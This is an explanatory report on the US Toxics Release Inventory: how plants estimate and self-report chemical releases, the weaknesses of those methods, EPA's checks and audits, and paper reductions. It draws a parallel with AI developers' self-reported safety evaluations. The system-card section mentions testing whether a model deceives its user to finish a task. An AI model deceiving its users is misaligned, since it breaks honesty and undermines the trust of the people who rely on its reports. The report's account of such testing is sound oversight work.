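# The Toxics Release Inventory as a precedent for unverified self-reported risk data

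## What is the Toxics Release Inventory, and why compare it with AI test results?

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public database of toxic chemical releases in the United States. Each year, industrial plants above a certain size report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how many pounds of each listed chemical they released to air, water or land, and EPA publishes the figures for each plant. The plants produce these figures themselves, largely by estimate, and outsiders check few of them. Companies that build advanced AI models likewise test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, so in both cases the public data on a hazard comes from the firm that creates it. TRI figures go back to 1987, so researchers have had time to compare them with other evidence, while AI developers' test results do not yet have such a history.

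### From Bhopal to section 313

On 2 December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, began leaking methyl isocyanate, an extremely toxic gas. The leak killed thousands of people overnight and thousands more through its after-effects. In 1985, a similar plant in West Virginia also had a serious release. According to EPA's *More on EPCRA*, the two events made Americans worry about how ready their towns were for a chemical emergency and what they could find out about toxic chemicals. Congress responded in 1986 by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA).

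Much of the Act concerns accidents like the gas leak at Bhopal, and it led communities around the country to set up emergency response systems. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, describe Section 313, which created the inventory, as a last-minute addition that drew little notice. They point out that it deals with routine releases, which are generally intentional and lawful. For example, solvent evaporates from a paint line every working day, and in the mid-1980s the neighbours had no easy way of learning how much.

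Three senators did most of the negotiating: Robert Stafford, a Vermont Republican who chaired the Environment and Public Works Committee, and the Democrats Frank Lautenberg and Lloyd Bentsen. David Sarokin and Warren Muir, who worked with the research group INFORM, explained to congressional staff why the public needed more data on toxic pollution. Ronald Outen, a committee staffer, championed the disclosure of routine releases and helped put the idea into legislative language. According to Graham and Miller, neither EPA nor most environmental groups cared much for the idea. Publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties, and it would add paperwork for an agency that already had too much. The sponsors replied that people had a "right to know" about toxic pollution where they lived or worked.

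The federal government also lacked basic information about toxic chemicals. By 1986 federal regulators had completed test rules for only 26 existing chemicals and had regulated just one class of chemicals as an unreasonable risk, the chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans. At about that time, the US National Research Council concluded that the country had no coherent picture of how key toxic chemicals moved through water, air and land.

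The first reports covered 1987 and were due on 1 July 1988. According to EPA (2015), more than 19,000 manufacturing plants submitted over 74,000 chemical reports in that round. The agency published the first data in 1989. Beierle (2003), in *Environmental Information Disclosure*, puts the total at 22,000 plants and around 6 billion pounds of chemicals.

### Who must report

A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of ten or more full-time employees, and handles more than a threshold amount of at least one listed chemical during the year. According to EPA's *Reporting for TRI Facilities*, the agency's Administrator can also order an individual plant to report.

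The law first covered manufacturers, and they still make up most of the list. Coverage now extends to industries such as metal mining, electric power generation and hazardous waste treatment (EPA, 2024), and natural gas processing plants were added for the 2022 reporting year. Some industries are only partly covered. A power station, for example, has to report only if it burns coal or oil to generate electricity for sale.

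The thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical that passes through the plant, not the amount that escapes. Under the U.S. Code's section *Toxic chemical release forms*, a plant must report each listed chemical that it "manufactured, processed, or otherwise used" above the threshold in the preceding calendar year. Processing a chemical roughly means putting it into a product for sale, as a paint maker does when it blends a solvent into paint. A workshop that cleans metal parts with the same solvent "otherwise uses" it. The threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical that the plant makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one that it otherwise uses.

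If the workshop buys 9,000 pounds of solvent in a year and lets all of it evaporate, it reports nothing. A paint maker that blends 26,000 pounds of the solvent into its product and loses none of it must still file a form. The thresholds apply to each chemical separately, so the workshop could use 9,000 pounds each of several listed solvents and still report nothing.

Congress phased in the 25,000-pound reporting threshold. The threshold was 75,000 pounds for the first reports, 50,000 for the second year and 25,000 for the third (U.S. Code, 2011). A plant could therefore appear in the data for the first time without changing its operations.

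These thresholds are far too high to be useful for some chemicals. Persistent bioaccumulative toxic chemicals break down slowly and build up in living things, so even small quantities matter, and EPA lowered their thresholds in a later rule, *Persistent bioaccumulative toxic (PBT) chemicals*. More recently, Congress directed EPA in a 2020 defence law to automatically add to the list certain PFAS, which belong to a large family of long-lasting fluorine compounds. The latest addition, PFHxS-Na, has a threshold of 100 pounds, according to Water Online (2026). Plants had to begin tracking it on 1 January 2026, and their first reports are due by 1 July 2027, a year and a half after the first releases they will cover.

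The data exclude anything outside these rules. EPA's *2024 TRI Preliminary Dataset* warns that it omits plants that do not have to report and chemicals below the thresholds. The data also exclude vehicles and most small businesses, however much they emit in total.

### What a plant reports

For each chemical above its threshold, the plant sends a separate form, called Form R, to EPA and to either the state or, if the plant is in Indian country, the tribe. Some plants may file a shorter Form A instead. On Form R, the plant gives its name, location and line of business, and says what it does with the chemical. It also reports the largest amount it had on site (as a range), how it treats or disposes of the waste, how well the treatment typically works, and how much it released during the year to each part of the environment. A senior official certifies the form. According to PolicyRisk's summary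 of the section, plants may use available data or reasonable estimates, and need not do any monitoring that other laws do not already require.

"Release" has a broader meaning in the inventory than in ordinary speech. It includes vapour from a vent and discharge to a river, but also waste that a plant buries in a landfill, injects into a deep well, or ships elsewhere for disposal. EPA adjusts its national totals to avoid counting shipped waste twice when the receiving site also reports it.

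At first, the public learned little about the waste that plants did not release. Section 6607 of the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 requires plants to also report how much of each chemical they recycled, burned for energy or treated, and any steps they took to create less waste, which the Act calls source reduction. Plants first reported recycling for 1991. The Act ranks source reduction first, then recycling, energy recovery and treatment, with disposal or release as the last resort.

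The inventory gives two national totals that are easy to confuse, one for all the chemical waste that plants managed and one for the part they released. Plants reported managing 34.6 billion pounds of listed chemicals as waste in 2023, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*. They recycled, burned for energy or treated 90% of it, and disposed of or otherwise released the other 10%.

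Section 313 does not limit any of these quantities. Limits come from other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, and from the permits that regulators issue under them. A plant that reports releasing a million pounds of methanol has complied with section 313, but failing to file a required form breaks the law even if the plant released very little.

### The inventory today

EPA's newest full analysis, published in August 2025, covers 2023. EPA's *Current Status and Planned Updates of TRI Tools*, last updated on 4 November 2026, gives no date for the next one. EPA (2025) released preliminary 2024 figures, reported by more than 21,000 plants, in August 2025 and updated them that November. The status page lists no data for 2025, although plants' reports for that year were due in July 2026. TRI Explorer, one of EPA's online tools for the data, is offline for maintenance.

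In the 2023 data, EPA counts 21,669 plants, 88% of them in manufacturing. Chemical manufacturers are the largest group, with 3,445 plants. All the plants together reported 3.3 billion pounds of releases. About two-thirds of that was disposal on land, most of it by metal mines, so a modest number of very large mines strongly affects the national total. EPA reports that total releases fell 54% over 25 years, but researchers dispute what that figure means.

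The list of chemicals has grown with each batch of PFAS. In January 2026 it held 799 individual chemicals and 33 chemical categories, according to ChemRadar's *U.S. Toxics Release Inventory is available* (2026). E&E News found that plants had filed figures for only 522 of the 827 chemicals subject to reporting for 2022.

### Pounds, toxicity and exposure

Plants report the weight of the chemicals they release, which is a poor guide to harm. A pound of methanol adds as much to a plant's total as a pound of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. Ammonia and methanol were the two chemicals that plants released to the air in the largest quantities in 2023. This is because industry handles so much of them, and they did not necessarily do the most harm.

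Totals can also hide changes in opposite directions. Graham and Miller compared the 1995 and 1999 reports and found that releases of all listed chemicals had fallen by 7%, while releases of known or suspected carcinogens had fallen by 16%. But three chemicals made up more than half of the carcinogen releases in 1999. Releases of dichloromethane had fallen by 40%, while those of styrene had risen by 26% and those of formaldehyde by 22%. Whether a particular town was better off depended on which of these chemicals its factories used.

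Even a figure weighted for toxicity would not measure how much of a chemical reaches people. That depends on where the chemical goes, how long it lasts there, the wind or groundwater, and how many people live nearby. Metal compounds in a mine's waste heap in an empty part of Nevada may weigh thousands of times more than the vapour from a factory vent beside a school, yet the vapour may be the greater danger to health. The metals can also do harm, since they do not degrade and can reach people through water or food, but their weight alone is not enough to tell whether they will reach anyone.

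EPA therefore treats risk as a separate calculation. Its Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators model combines plants' reports with other information to give numeric scores for potential health impacts. EPA last updated the model in March 2024, according to its *TRI Toolbox*, so the scores lag behind the reported pounds. Another EPA product, AirToxScreen, uses several of the agency's data sets to estimate health risks from hazardous air pollutants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026) reported that in April 2026 EPA released new air toxics data without cancer risk estimates, for the first time in nearly 25 years. Communities had relied on those estimates for decades to hold polluters to account, according to *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026). People who live near a plant can still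 look up how many pounds it reported, but it has become harder to work out what those pounds mean for their health.

### System cards and self-reported evaluations

The AI industry's closest equivalent to a Form R is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new AI model and gives the results of its safety tests. Much of the evidence in it comes from self-reported evaluations, which are tests of a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour that the developer designs, runs and reports itself.

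To test whether a model could break into a company's computers, a developer's staff might build a practice network with weaknesses in it, give the model a human intruder's tools, and count how many of its attempts succeed. To test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, they might ask it technical questions and have specialists grade the answers. To test its behaviour, they might give it a task that deceiving its user would help it finish, and record how often it does so. The published result is typically a success rate or a score, with some account of how the staff obtained it.

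An AI model's test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make through prompts, tools and training to bring out the most the model can do. A model that fails when given one plain instruction may succeed with better software and twenty more tries. A reader who sees only a low score therefore can't tell whether the model or the test was weak.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that the largest AI developers should have to publish a system card summarising their test procedures, the results and the measures they took in response. They would publish the card when they deploy a model and update it after any substantial revision, but could leave out details that might endanger public safety or the model's security. Anthropic suggests identifying large developers by cut-offs such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research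 or capital spending. It wants to keep the rules light, partly because it expects any given test method to be out of date within months. Developers would also certify that they follow their own published safety frameworks, and lying about this would be illegal. When Anthropic made the proposal in July 2025, it described such disclosures as voluntary at the time. It wanted a legal requirement partly so that developers could not withdraw them as their models became more powerful.

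## How does a plant arrive at its figure, and who checks it?

A plant can report a release without ever measuring it, because section 313 allows "reasonable estimates". The U.S. Code sets no margin of error for deciding whether an estimate is reasonable.

Some plants have measurements, either because a permit requires them or because the company chose to take them. EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* says a plant should estimate if it has no such data or knows that the data do not properly represent its releases. EPA acknowledged in its *1998 Q and A document* that the accuracy of the figures therefore depends on the amount and quality of each plant's data.

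On Form R the plant also states whether it arrived at its figures by measurement, mass balance, a published emission factor, or another method, such as an engineering calculation. It keeps the calculation itself and does not submit it with the form. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Program Information*, anyone who searches the database can look up which method the plant used.

### Measurement

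A plant measures what leaves a stack by multiplying the concentration of the chemical in the gas by the gas's flow rate, which gives pounds per hour. Some stacks have instruments that run all year. At others, a technician takes samples over a few hours and the plant scales the result up to a year, which is accurate only if those hours were typical. A test during steady running misses start-ups, breakdowns and any time when the pollution controls were off.

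EPA's *Data Quality Program*, an appendix to the 1994 data, gives a rough idea of how much measurement improves accuracy. EPA thought an estimate might be within 20% of the true amount if the plant had monitored the release, but much less accurate if the samples were few or unrepresentative. For fugitive emissions, such as leaks from valves, seals and tanks, EPA thought an estimate made without monitoring data could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred. These emissions are also the hardest to measure, because they escape from many small points instead of a stack where a plant could install an instrument.

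### Mass balance

In a mass balance, the plant adds up how much of a chemical came in, subtracts what left in products and waste, and counts the remainder as released. This requires only purchase records, product recipes and stock counts, which most factories keep anyway. Congress ordered a National Academy of Sciences study of the method in the same section of the law, partly to assess whether mass balances could show how accurate the release reports were. Congress did not require every plant to submit a mass balance.

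The method's weakness is that it often finds a small number by subtracting one large number from another. Suppose that a paint maker buys 100,000 pounds of solvent in a year and calculates that 97,000 pounds left in its paint. (This plant and those in the worked examples below are invented.) It reports the remaining 3,000 pounds as released. If the product figure is off by up to 1%, or 970 pounds, the true release could be anywhere from 2,030 to 3,970 pounds, which is up to 32% below or above the reported figure.

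The method multiplies any percentage error in the product figure by the ratio of product to release, which here is 97 to 3. If the plant had lost half its solvent, the ratio would be 1 to 1, and a 1% error in the product figure would cause only a 1% error in the release. The method is therefore least accurate for a plant that loses very little of what it handles. In its 1994 appendix, EPA likewise expected the largest errors when a release was a small percentage of the amount processed.

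Errors of 1% are easy to make. The solvent content in a recipe may be rounded, and drums may be slightly over-filled. Solvent still in a storage tank on 31 December also counts as a release unless someone remembers to subtract it.

### Emission factors

An emission factor is a published average release per unit of activity or equipment. A plant multiplies the factor by its own figure, such as the tons of coal it burned or its number of valves times the hours they were in use. This is usually the cheapest method because it needs only a count and a table of factors.

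Regulators in Los Angeles were using emission factors by the 1950s to trace the sources of smog without testing every site, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Most of the EPA's pollution estimates are unreliable* (2018). The US Public Health Service published the first comprehensive list in 1965, and EPA later took it over. By 2018 EPA had 22,693 factors. It had rated about 62% of them "below average" or "poor", had not rated nearly 22%, and had updated only one in six.

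Even a good factor describes an average, and EPA warned that about half of all sites would release more than their factors predicted. If the factor is right on average, the errors should roughly cancel in a national total, but that does not help someone who lives beside one of the dirtier plants. Jim Southerland, an engineer who helped develop the factors at EPA between 1971 and 1996, told the Center that the aim had been to give a broad picture of pollution. He was frustrated to see regulators write the factors into the permits of individual plants.

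Leaks are a particular problem for this method because a few bad valves can release more than all the good ones together. A plant with 2,000 valves and a factor of 0.0002 pounds per valve per hour would estimate a release of about 3,500 pounds over the 8,760 hours in a year. But if 20 of those valves have worn seals and each leaks 0.05 pounds an hour, those 20 release 8,760 pounds a year and the other 1,980 release about 3,470. The true total is then about 12,200 pounds, with over 70% coming from 1% of the valves. The plant's estimate is less than a third of that total, even though it counted its valves and did the arithmetic correctly.

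A well-made factor would allow for this, because the researchers who derived it would have tested enough valves at enough ordinary plants to include some leaking ones, which raise the average. The factor will be too low if they mostly tested well-kept plants, or if the plant using it is in worse repair than the plants they tested. The Center lists poor allowance for ageing equipment among the common faults.

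Government auditors have criticised the factors for decades. In 1996 the agency's internal watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General, found in *Emission Factor Development* that EPA was not producing new and revised factors as fast as its air programmes needed them, and that funding seemed inadequate. According to the Center, the auditors also warned that EPA's lack of money had made it dependent on studies by industry, which could lead to factors that understated pollution.

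*Air Pollution* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that large plants based most of their air emissions figures on generic emission factors, although EPA officials generally considered direct methods more reliable. It also found that EPA did little to oversee how states checked the figures. *EPA Can Improve Emissions Factors Development and Management* (2006), by EPA's Office of Inspector General, noted some progress but found that about 80% of emissions reporting nationally relied on factors. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the report also concluded that factors had significantly underestimated the pollution from several industries.

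The 80% figure and GAO's findings cover air emissions reporting in general, including what plants send to state regulators, so the share for the inventory may differ. But a plant that has used a factor for its state report has little reason to work out a new number for its Form R.

Companies defend the factors mainly on practical grounds. When EPA asked in 2009 how to improve the system, firms from power generators to car makers wanted to keep it as it was, arguing that they sometimes had no other data. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, worried that if its members gave EPA more measurements to improve the factors, someone might use them for enforcement. This worry is an obstacle to better factors, because the plants are an obvious source of better data. In 1990, Congress had given EPA six months to provide up-to-date factors for everything that contributes to ozone smog, and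 had told it to review them every three years after that. EPA missed both deadlines, according to the Center.

### Engineering calculations

An engineer can also calculate a release from the properties of the chemical and the design of the equipment. For example, the engineer might estimate how much solvent evaporates from a tank from the solvent's vapour pressure, the temperature and how often the tank is filled and emptied. This method can work well for simple equipment that runs as designed.

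The calculation goes wrong when the equipment does not perform as the engineer assumed. Suppose a plant sends 50,000 pounds of a chemical through a treatment unit that, according to its maker, destroys 99% of what enters. The plant reports a release of 500 pounds. If the unit is old and destroys only 97%, the true release is 1,500 pounds. An error of two percentage points in the assumed performance has left the reported figure at a third of the true one.

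A plant may combine several methods on one form, and someone has to choose the assumptions for each. Todd Cloud, a consultant who has worked for both industry and environmental groups, told ProPublica that the data are often "80% math and 20% art".

### Estimating what a sewage works does

Some plants must also estimate what happens to their chemicals at someone else's site. A factory that sends wastewater to a public sewage works has to report how much of each chemical the works treated and how much it released. The sewage works itself does not have to report to the inventory.

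EPA's software offers default percentages for how much of a chemical the treatment works releases and how much it destroys. These defaults were crude until 2013. According to *Response to Management Alert Report* (Dunn, 2019), a memo from an EPA assistant administrator to the inspector general's office, the software assumed that the works released 100% of any metal, because treatment cannot destroy a metal, and destroyed 100% of everything else. For the 2013 reporting year, EPA replaced the second assumption with rates from experiments, so some of each non-metal now counted as released. A plant with better information can overwrite the defaults.

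*Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis Are 99 Percent* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2020) found that, for 2014 to 2017, plants had changed the defaults for about 35% of their transfers to sewage works. The changes lowered reported releases by about 3.4 million pounds overall, or roughly 19%. Plants do not have to send EPA any evidence for a change, although they must keep certain records and show them if EPA inspects or asks. The inspector general's auditors concluded that EPA could not tell whether the changes were right.

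In some cases at least one plant had to be wrong. Two factories sent lead to the same sewage works, and one reported that the works released 37% of it while the other reported 100%. The auditors reasoned that the works treats lead from both factories the same way. In the 2017 data they found more than 800 cases where plants sent the same chemical to the same works but used different percentages.

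Plants reported nearly 15 billion pounds of releases over those four years, and the changes lowered that total by about 0.02%, but they could matter much more to people who live downstream of a particular sewage works. EPA agreed to review the changed percentages each year and to stop letting plants keep them from the public.

### The 2019 alert

The same audit had already found an error by EPA itself. In early 2019, the auditors added up total releases from EPA's public database, and their totals differed from those of the agency's staff. The acting inspector general thought this serious enough to announce before the audit was finished, in *Certain Toxic Release Inventory Data Disclosed to the Public Are Inaccurate* (Sheehan, 2019, report 19-N-0115).

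Two ready-made searches on EPA's website understated total releases for 2013 to 2017 because of an error by EPA, not because plants had misreported. When EPA changed its assumptions about sewage works in 2013, it failed to update the searches, which went on treating every non-metal as completely destroyed.

Dunn replied on 23 April that EPA had fixed one search in February and the other in March, before the alert came out, and that the alert might overstate the effect. For 2017 the searches had left out 30.6 million pounds from a total of 3.96 billion, or just under 0.8%, and the share was below 1% in all the other years too. The forms plants had filed were correct and open to the public throughout. The inspector general's office accepted the response on 31 July (Sheehan 2019, *OIG Reply to EPA's Response to Management Alert*) and later tested a sample of the corrected data.

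The alert is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of plants' reports, but it does show how an error can last. The wrong totals stayed on a public website, where researchers and residents could use them, until auditors happened to calculate the same number in a different way.

### Filing the form

Since 2013 plants have had to file online through EPA's TRI-MEweb software. The software prevents many of the mistakes that were common on paper forms and prompts the plant to check entries that look odd. A senior official then certifies for the plant that the report is accurate and complete, although in most cases the figure is an estimate.

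When forms came in on paper, EPA staff typed them into the database. The agency checked 3% of the records for 1994 and found that its staff had entered over 99.9% of the data correctly, up from 97.5% for 1987. These rates measure how accurately EPA copied the plants' numbers, not whether the numbers were right.

To get missing forms, EPA sends reminders before the 1 July deadline and contacts plants that reported the year before but have not done so again. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that forms arriving between July and the mid-October cutoff accounted for about 5% of reported releases for 2013 to 2017. Forms that arrived after the cutoff accounted for less than 0.5% for the years to 2016. But the auditors looked only at plants that filed late and did not try to find plants that should have filed and never did.

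### EPA's queries

EPA usually questions plants about their figures in two rounds. The first comes in the summer, just after the reporting deadline, and is meant to protect the national totals. Staff contact the plants with the largest changes since the previous year, the largest releases to air or water, the largest releases of persistent bioaccumulative chemicals, and the highest or most changed risk scores. The second round comes early the next spring, and its focus varies. It may cover plants that reported exactly the same quantities as the year before, or plants that had a large amount of a volatile chemical on site but reported little or no release to air. EPA may also contact plants that reported to another programme but not to the inventory. An earlier version of EPA's *TRI Data Quality* page also mentions contacting plants whose figures differed significantly from those they had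 given to other EPA programmes.

*How Consistent Is Your Emissions Data?* (2018), by the environmental consultancy ALL4, reproduces the wording of a typical EPA query. EPA names the discrepancy, adds that the plant has not necessarily made an error, and asks it to check. The plant has about 30 days to reply that the figure is correct, or that it will revise or withdraw the form. EPA's earlier account of the process also leaves the plant to determine whether an error occurred. If the error could affect the published national data, EPA headquarters may follow it up or pass it to a regional office.

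These checks mostly compare a plant's figure with other figures from the same plant. They are good at catching a misplaced decimal point, because the number jumps, but poor at catching a method that is wrong in the same way every year. The invented plant with 2,000 valves could report 3,500 pounds year after year. If EPA asked why the number never changed, the plant could truthfully answer that it had the same valves and had used the same factor, without anyone having looked at the valves.

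A plant can revise or withdraw a form whenever it has better information, and EPA encourages this. Being able to revise makes it easier for plants to admit mistakes and lets the database improve over time, but it also means a plant loses little by filing a rough number first. EPA does not revise its published annual analyses, so later corrections appear only in the database and in the next year's analysis.

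### Penalties

EPA can take action against a plant that files a form with serious errors or files no form at all, but according to ProPublica its penalties are almost always for failing to report. One reason is that a missing form is much easier to prove. To prove a figure wrong, EPA would have to show that the plant's estimate was unreasonable, usually without any measurement to compare it with. Several former regulators told ProPublica that this would not be worth the enormous effort, since the inventory is not usually tied to the agency's enforcement work.

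Inspectors have sometimes checked the quality of the figures. In 1995, EPA carried out about 70 inspections that covered data quality as well as failure to report, enough to reach roughly 0.3% of the plants then in the inventory. EPA also sends notices to plants that omit required information or misidentify a chemical, and a plant that ignores a notice may face a civil penalty.

This makes filing the safer choice for a plant manager who is unsure whether to file. EPA's surveyors met managers who thought this way. One organic chemicals plant had reported xylene, a solvent, every year since 1987. In 1995 its xylene use fell below the threshold, but its managers filed anyway because they feared that stopping might set off an audit. A paper mill used 9,700 pounds of chlorine, just under the 10,000-pound threshold, and also filed to be safe.

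### What surveyors found when they visited

Both plants took part in a series of site surveys in which EPA sent people to go through plants' records and redo their calculations. The surveys were voluntary and confidential, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports*.

The first survey covered 156 plants and their reports for 1987. Together, the plants had understated their releases by only 2%, because most of the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The individual figures were much less accurate. More than three-quarters of the non-zero estimates were within a factor of two of the surveyors' best estimate, but about 15% were wrong by a factor of ten or more. For 1988, EPA visited 90 plants in chemicals, petroleum refining and metal fabrication, and found that their combined total was about right.

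These results support using the inventory for national totals much more than for comparing one plant with its neighbour. Even the 2% needs care, because the surveyors took no measurements. They checked whether each plant had made good use of the available data and methods, so if a standard emission factor was too low, the plant and the surveyor would get the same wrong answer. A surveyor who visited the invented plant with leaking valves would have confirmed its figure of 3,500 pounds.

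EPA surveyed more plants for 1994 and 1995. One chapter of the resulting report, *Threshold Determinations*, covers whether plants filed the right forms. For each listed chemical at a plant, surveyors worked out whether the amount exceeded the threshold and compared their answer with what the plant had done. The last column below, calculated from the report's rounded percentages, gives the share of legally required forms that plants did not file.

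| Year and industry | Required form not filed | Unneeded form filed | All wrong decisions | Share of required forms missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, furniture | 1% | 1% | 2% | about 3% |
| 1994, inorganic chemicals | 8% | 8% | 16% | about 16% |
| 1994, paint | 5% | 2% | 7% | about 16% |
| 1994, rubber and plastics | 2% | 0% | 2% | about 8% |
| 1995, paper | 0% | 2% | 2% | about 0% |
| 1995, organic chemicals | 1% | 11% | 12% | about 1% |

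According to the report's summary, plants correctly decided whether to report over 90% of chemicals. That is true across the surveys as a whole, but it counts every chemical that a plant used in small amounts and rightly left out. People who rely on the inventory would care more about how many required forms are missing. Among paint makers and inorganic chemical makers, about one in six was. These rates rest on few cases, since surveyors found only 17 missing forms for 1994 and one for 1995. The surveys were also voluntary, so the most careless plants may not have taken part.

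Most of the missing forms came from oversight or bad arithmetic. One paint maker reported its xylene but missed ethylbenzene, another listed chemical, because it had not read the safety sheet showing that the mixture was 15% ethylbenzene. A consultant for a plastics maker filed forms for the same chemicals every year without recalculating, and missed toluene when the plant began using more of it. Many of the unneeded forms came from confusion about changes to the rules. For example, a paint maker reported acetone after EPA took it off the list.

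Industries whose plants more often calculated the amounts, instead of assuming they were above or below the threshold, made fewer errors. Most plants calculated them from purchase records, corrected for changes in stock. This is a sensible way to apply the threshold, which depends on how much of a chemical passes through a plant, but it does not show how much escapes.

### Boeing's Portland plant

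Boeing made this mistake at a factory near Portland, Oregon, that makes metal parts for airliners. The plant reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds to the air for 2015, 1,954 pounds for 2016, and 5,556 pounds for 2017. The figure stayed at about that level for the next two years.

The plant's chromium figures would have been alarming if they had been right. Hexavalent chromium, which aircraft makers use to protect parts from corrosion, causes lung cancer. Form R does not separate it from trivalent chromium, which is not a known carcinogen. Because the plant makes aircraft parts, EPA assumed that about a fifth of its chromium was hexavalent. When ProPublica's reporters used EPA's modelled data to map cancer risk from industrial air pollution across the country, this plant alone made Portland appear to be one of the worst places.

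A reporter investigated what looked like a scandal and found nothing to support it. None of the 39 people interviewed, including workers at the plant, had heard of a rise in emissions. An old EPA survey had found that chrome-plating shops, including the one at this factory, released on average closer to one pound of chromium a year. Boeing had also told Oregon's environmental regulator that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016. A fifth of the figure it gave EPA for that year would be about 390 pounds, more than 700 times as much.

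The state's records settled the question, because Oregon requires plants to submit the calculations behind their figures and its staff check them. Staff gave ProPublica the plant's detailed calculations, stack tests and safety data sheets, and five air quality scientists confirmed that these supported the lower number. In 2016 Boeing had begun counting all the chromium-containing material it bought. It had not subtracted what stayed on the aircraft parts or what its pollution controls captured, which together made up most of the material. The company admitted over-reporting and promised to amend its forms.

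EPA told ProPublica that it had flagged the plant's chromium figures. Staff had contacted the plant about the accuracy of some of its data, and the plant "told them the data were accurate". EPA apparently took no further action, and the wrong figures remained uncorrected for four years.

The error made Boeing's plant look far dirtier than it was, and the company could have corrected it at any time without penalty. If EPA's query did not lead even this plant to find its mistake, there is little reason to expect a query to work better on a plant whose mistake made it look cleaner than it was.

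ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 plants that seemed to cause the highest cancer risks to confirm their figures for 2014 to 2018. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said they had made errors. Some had put a number in the wrong place or used the wrong method, and others, like Boeing, had reported the amount they bought as the amount they released. The 29% can't be applied to the whole inventory, because ProPublica chose plants with unusually high apparent risks, and a plant that overstates its releases is more likely to be in that group. Its reporters also pointed out that companies are much more willing to correct a figure that is too high than one that is too low.

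## How much of the fall in reported releases happened only on paper?

If Boeing had corrected only its later forms, the inventory would have shown chromium releases at its Portland plant falling by thousands of pounds while the factory ran as before. This would have been a paper reduction, a fall in reported releases without an equal fall in actual releases. Part of the large national fall in reported releases is also a paper reduction.

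### What the headline figures count

The best-known figure is a 46% fall in reported releases between 1988 and 1999. Graham and Miller took it from EPA data that covered only manufacturers and left out chemicals whose listing had changed since 1988, such as aluminium oxide and ammonia. EPA also gave the 46% as a figure for manufacturing. Most of the fall came early, with reported releases dropping 37% in the five years to 1993, 10% in the next five and 4% in the last year.

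EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) gives the agency's newest long-run figure, a 54% fall in reported releases from 1998 to 2023. This figure covers every industry in the inventory, including metal mines and power stations, which first reported for 1998. Plants reported 3.3 billion pounds for 2023, which implies a 1998 total of about 7.2 billion.

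EPA's *Trends in Releases* (2024) shows that reported releases fell 21% from 2013 to 2022. Metal mines contributed most to the fall by reporting less disposal on land. Releases to air fell 26%, mainly because of power stations, and discharges to water fell 9%. Total releases also fell 21% from 2014 to 2023, but manufacturers' releases fell only 15%. The 21% figure therefore overstates how much cleaner the typical factory has become.

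### Why the figures cannot be joined

The 46% fall by 1999 and the 54% fall from about the same date describe different groups of plants, so multiplying them together does not show that only a quarter of the original amount is left. According to Environmental Defense's *1999 Right-To-Know Data On Toxic Chemical Releases Issued Today*, metal mines accounted for 51% of all releases reported for 1999 and electric utilities for another 15%. The earlier series leaves out both industries, which account for two-thirds of the pounds in the later one.

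Comparing the raw totals is also misleading, because it suggests that releases more than doubled. According to EPA (2018), manufacturers reported 1.7 billion pounds for 1999 on the restricted list of chemicals, while all plants reported almost 4.1 billion pounds for 2007.

Changes to the list of chemicals can distort a trend just as badly. Sodium sulphate made up 95% of the pounds released to water in the first reports, according to EPA. Anyone may petition EPA to remove a chemical from the list, and removing sodium sulphate would have cut the reported total for water by 95% without any plant releasing less. *Tracking Toxic Chemical Pollution* (Orum 1992), written for journalists on behalf of a coalition of environmental groups, reports that EPA had received nearly 50 petitions to remove chemicals by 1992. Adding chemicals or industries raises the reported total. EPA roughly doubled the list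 in the mid-1990s, and reported releases rose 1% in 2022 because natural gas processing plants had just started reporting.

The 46% figure corrects for changes in coverage by comparing only the chemicals and industries that were subject to reporting in every year. Two problems remain. First, Congress was still phasing in the threshold for making or processing a chemical, which halved between 1988 and 1989. Some plants entered the data only for that reason, so in this respect the 46% understates the fall. Second, if a plant replaces a listed solvent with one that is unlisted, or that EPA added later, the series shows a fall even if the new solvent is just as harmful.

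Using a constant list also does not correct for a change in what counts as a release. In January 2001 a federal court in Colorado issued a decision that, according to Environmental Defense, would end nearly all reporting by mines if upheld. Mines then reported half of the national total, so the decision could cut that total nearly in half even if no mine disposed of less waste.

### Which reductions count as real

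EPA's *Reasons Facility Release and Transfer Estimates Change*, published with the 1994 data, separates real changes from paper ones. It counts a reduction as real if less of the chemical left the plant, whatever the reason. The plant may have fixed leaks, installed pollution controls, sent more waste to recycling or made less of its product. Paper changes come from a new way of estimating, a new reading of the instructions, a reporting exemption the plant had not used before, or an error made in one year but not the next.

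Orum used a wider term, "phantom reductions", which also covered waste sent to recyclers and falls in production. The difference in definitions explains some of the disagreement about how much of the decline was real. When a factory closes, its neighbours breathe less solvent, so the reduction is real by EPA's definition. But the closure isn't evidence that industry has become cleaner, and solvent releases may rise again if another factory takes over the orders. The rest of this section uses EPA's definition and treats production separately.

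### New estimates and new labels

Changing the method is the simplest way to produce a paper reduction. The invented plant with 2,000 valves reported about 3,500 pounds a year. If it switches to an emission factor half as large, its reported release falls to 1,750 pounds, though the valves leak as much as before. The new factor may well be better, but the trend is still wrong unless the plant also recalculates its earlier years. Orum advised reporters to ask companies whether they had done so.

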